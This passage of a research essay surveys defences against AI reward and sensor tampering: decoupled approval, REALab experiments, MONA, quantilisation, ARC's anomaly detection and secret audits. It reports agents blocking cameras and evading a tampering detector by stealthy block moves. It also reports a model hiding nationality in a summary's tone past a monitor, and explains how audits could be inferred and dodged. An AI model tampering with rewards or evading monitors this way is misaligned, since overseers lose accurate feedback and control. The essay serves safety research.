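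But the tag's replies prove only that the tag is responding. Someone has to attach it to the right object, and the tag must detect any attempt to remove it and erase its key in time. This shifts the need for trust from the camera to the tag's tamper sensors. It is also not obvious where to put a tag when the task is to write useful software.

*Checksum Sensor Alignment*, a short proposal, would use the agent to find the weak points in the same kind of vault. It assumes ten sensors, all of which the agent can hack. The operator tells the agent to take the simplest actions that make nine sensors agree and one disagree. The agent has probably hacked the one that disagrees, so the operator studies how, repairs the weakness and repeats the process until the agent can no longer produce the disagreement.

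This inference is only probable, because an agent that removed the diamond and hacked the nine agreeing sensors would produce the same pattern. If those nine share a network, one intrusion might be simpler than a separate attack on the tenth. Asking an agent to falsify one sensor also reveals only the easiest way to falsify that sensor, which may be unrelated to the easiest way to falsify all ten. The exercise is useful as a security test, but an agent's failure to hack one sensor on request doesn't show that it couldn't hack them all.

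### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action that falsifies the agent's score also gets the benefit of the false score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account, so at each step it only needs to prefer the action with the highest rating. Training repeats four steps:

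1. The agent draws an action from its current policy and, independently, draws a second action from the same policy as a query.
2. It carries out the action and asks the supervisor to rate the query.
3. It receives a rating, which the action may have falsified.
4. It makes the query more likely or less likely according to that rating.

Suppose an agent can either drive the cart to the mark, which deserves a rating of 1, or falsify the rating channel, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating it receives. It currently does each half the time.

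| Action being rated | Average rating, ordinary training | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the mark | 1 | 6 |
| Falsify the channel | 10 | 5 |

Under decoupled approval, the agent still falsifies the channel on half of the steps, but this raises both averages by 5, so driving keeps its correct lead of 1.

The general proof is short. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy chooses query k, and let w be the policy's weights. The agent updates them by

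w ← w + α · D̂ · ∇log π(k), where D̂ = D(k) + c

Here D(k) is the true rating, c is the false amount, α sets the size of the update, and ∇log π(k) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes k more likely. Since the agent draws its action and its query independently, the average contribution of c is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k). The second average is always zero because the action probabilities add up to one. So on average, the agent learns what it would have learned from honest ratings.

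Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. The agent's ranking of actions converges to the supervisor's if the program corrects for how often it queries each action. Without that correction, the agent can still tamper.

The majority vote described earlier requires more than 2q states to report on each reward. Decoupled approval has no such requirement, and it works for any size of c, although a large c makes individual updates noisier. However, c must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering replaces every rating with a constant, the agent learns nothing.

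The assumption also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. An assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is a good thing. They concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method can still work while such actions are rare, but they haven't proved it. If the agent takes a self-aggrandising action 1% of the time, and this adds 10 to that action's own rating, the agent's average rating rises by only 0.1, but if it takes the action half the time, the average rises by 5. So the protection is strongest early in training and weakens if the action becomes common.

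### A reward stored in two blocks

Testing such methods requires a simulated world where the agent can tamper with its own reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one, a three-dimensional environment with no separate reward channel. The simulator encodes each reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent learns from the distance it finds. The agent can therefore change the reward by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading.

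In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lay behind a door that the agent could open by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
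|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval with Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval with policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

(Policy gradients are the kind of update shown in the formula above.) The last row matters because its agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, yet they still moved in 6% of its episodes. One version of decoupled approval had the same rate.

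Approval feedback removed much of the tampering even without decoupling. Those agents optimized only the rating for the current step, so they had no incentive to look for the blocks. They tampered when they came across a block on the way to the apples.

The detector flagged every episode that contained tampering when the agent had trained without it. An agent that trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Control theorists call this a stealthy attack, and nobody programmed the agent to use it.

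However, the experiment tested decoupled approval with ratings from a nearly ideal supervisor, a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took and predict their consequences, which is harder than rating something that happened. The figures are also averages of only two training runs for most methods.

### Approving one step at a time

*MONA* (2025) develops the part of this approach that doesn't depend on decoupling. The agent optimises each step only for that step's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of it, and training never passes later rewards back to earlier steps. In a small grid world with two boxes, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then put both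 in the hole. An agent with a horizon of one step never learned to block the camera.

Another test showed that the source of the approval was critical. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each loan from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, which a monitor looking for any mention of nationality missed. *MONA*'s step-by-step training prevented this when a language model judged the summaries directly. The signalling returned when the researchers instead had a fixed model decide each loan from the summary and rated the summary by the score of that decision. A rating computed from outcomes puts the outcome measurement back into the reward channel, so the overseer has to judge in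 advance whether each step looks sensible.

The method doesn't help when the agent can cheat in a single step, for example by writing a program that hard-codes the answers its tests expect. *MONA* argues that such tricks are usually easier to detect, and advises designers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Relying on the overseer's evaluation also limits what the agent can achieve, because it gets no credit for a good move whose value the overseer can't recognise.

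### Settling for a good score

Designers who have only an ordinary reward signal, with no supervisor to rate each step, can use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It protects against false rewards by making the agent less selective. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that visits every state, lists those where the observed reward is at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Unlike an agent that maximises observed reward, it usually avoids corrupt states if they make up a minority of its list.

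Let there be N states, at most q of them corrupt. Suppose high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states are on the list. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q/((1 − δ)N), and any other state on the list pays at least δ. The average true reward per step is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

A higher threshold raises the reward in honest states but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt choice more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), and it gives

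regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If two of 2,000 states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 and at least 63 states are on the list. The quantiliser then has at most about a 3% chance of choosing a corrupt state, and its regret is at most 0.06 per step. An agent that maximises observed reward could have a regret of 0.9995 under the same assumptions. If 200 of the 2,000 states are corrupt, the quantiliser's regret bound rises to 0.53.

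Everitt and colleagues also tried this on a grid of 25 tiles. Each goal tile gave a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile appeared to give 1 but its true reward was 0. The other tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
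| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did better in every case, but the results varied widely between runs because each run tends to settle on one tile. With a single goal tile and δ = 0.8, it earned far less than the 0.45 expected from picking the goal or the corrupt tile with equal probability. The grid also violates the assumption that high rewards are common, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

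The guarantee depends on corrupt choices being rare among high-scoring ones. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible for an agent that hijacks its own reward, since overriding a sensor may take a long, deliberate sequence of actions. It is less plausible for a coding agent, for which many simple edits may produce a perfect score.

In most real tasks, an agent also can't stay in one good state, so it has to choose among whole policies. Choosing at random among the highest-scoring policies can fail badly, because a thousand of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that accounts for where each policy's reward comes from, but it has to evaluate every policy first, and they offer it only as theory.

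### Why a prediction looks good

An overseer who could look inside the agent might detect tampering that no sensor reveals. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict footage of a safe diamond under one plan because the diamond will be safe, and under another because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposes finding the explanation for these predictions in ordinary cases, then checking whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction.

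Honest readings agree because they all reflect the same object, whereas false readings agree because someone designed them to. If the model's internal calculation reflects that difference, the overseer could find it even when every camera gives false readings, a case in which the recovery theorems give no guarantee.

But two different mechanisms can still be very hard to tell apart. Christiano's example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing a^n by n leaves a remainder of a. Every prime passes for every a, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a.

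The number 561 is an exception. It equals 3 × 11 × 17, so it isn't prime, but it passes the Fermat test for every a because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each of which is one less than a prime factor of 561. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. If someone who knew only the Fermat test asked an AI system for a large prime with a property that is rare among primes, they might get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to good camera readings might find tampering if honest success is rare.

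The Miller–Rabin test can detect composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, such as 561, because it also looks at square roots. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. But mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had tests like Miller–Rabin, and nobody knows an automatic way to get from the first kind of test to the second. Training might likewise produce a good predictor but no efficient way to tell apart the reasons for its predictions.

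Christiano knows of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms are provably this hard to tell apart, but guesses there is only about a 20% chance that a general theorem is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If there is no efficient method for telling mechanisms apart, other ways of interpreting the model also fail, because they would need the same method.

ARC has since turned to a more basic problem. Its 2025 work, as *Competing with sampling* explains, concentrated on understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the main success so far, a method that uses the weights of networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to estimate their average output without running them. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes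 came within 30% of the right probability for events a hundred times too rare for sampling to measure. That matters for tampering, which may never show up in a sample of ordinary behaviour. But these networks had random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is still an open problem.

ARC has mostly paused its work on detecting good results that arise for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, acknowledges that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also says most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record the network's structure as training adds it.

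Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. *Returning to ARC* gives a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that more modest detectors, similar to those in the previous section, can already work very well on some tasks.

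### Audits the agent can't foresee

Operators can also check a few results using a method the agent can't influence, without telling it which ones. Like a watermark, such an audit depends on a secret, and like an authenticated reading, it provides some data that the attacker can't falsify.

No plant model connects separate pieces of software, so auditing one gives little information about the next, and the operator has to rely on statistics. If an agent falsified 5% of a large batch of results, 60 random audits would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified result. If it falsified only one result out of 1,000, 60 audits would have a 6% chance of finding it. Random audits therefore work well against habitual tampering but poorly against a single important falsification.

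Operators can also deter tampering with audits and penalties. Suppose an undetected falsified result gains the agent 1 point, and an audit always exposes falsification. If the operator audits 5% of results, the penalty has to exceed 19 points for honesty to score higher on average. This works only if the agent can't recognise which results will be audited. If it can, it will falsify only the others, however large the penalty.

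The audits are hard to keep secret during training. An agent might notice a hidden camera, or infer that one exists from its designers' habits. It can also learn from each penalty what the camera can see. Christiano warns that agents trained on penalties may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid penalties.

Operators can protect the secret by keeping a sensor out of training altogether. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector only to decide whether to deploy an agent, so the agent gets no training signal about how to evade it. This protection weakens if designers keep adjusting and retraining until an agent passes, because they are selecting for agents that pass the check, whether or not those agents are honest.

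The table lists what each proposal assumes about the agent.

| Proposal | The agent's reach | The agent's knowledge | Channels it may corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, hardened sensors | Falsifying them must be harder than doing the task | It may know every sensor | At most s for guaranteed detection |
| Cryptographic seal | It can't detach the tag or extract the key | It may know everything except the key | Any number of cameras |
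| Deliberately disagreeing sensor | It can't hide its methods from the operator | It may know the whole scheme | Falsifying one must be simpler than falsifying the other nine |
| Decoupled approval | It can't make the false amount depend on the query | It may know the whole scheme | Any number |
| Approval of each step | It can't cheat within a single step | It may know the overseer's standards | Any number, if corrupting them takes several steps |
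| Quantilisation | It may reach corrupt states | It needn't know which states are corrupt | At most q, which must be few compared with the high-reward states |
| Reading the predictor | It can't scramble its own workings | Its calculations must differ between real and faked success | All of them |
| Secret audits | It can't alter the audited measurements | It can't tell which results the operator will audit | All except the audited ones |
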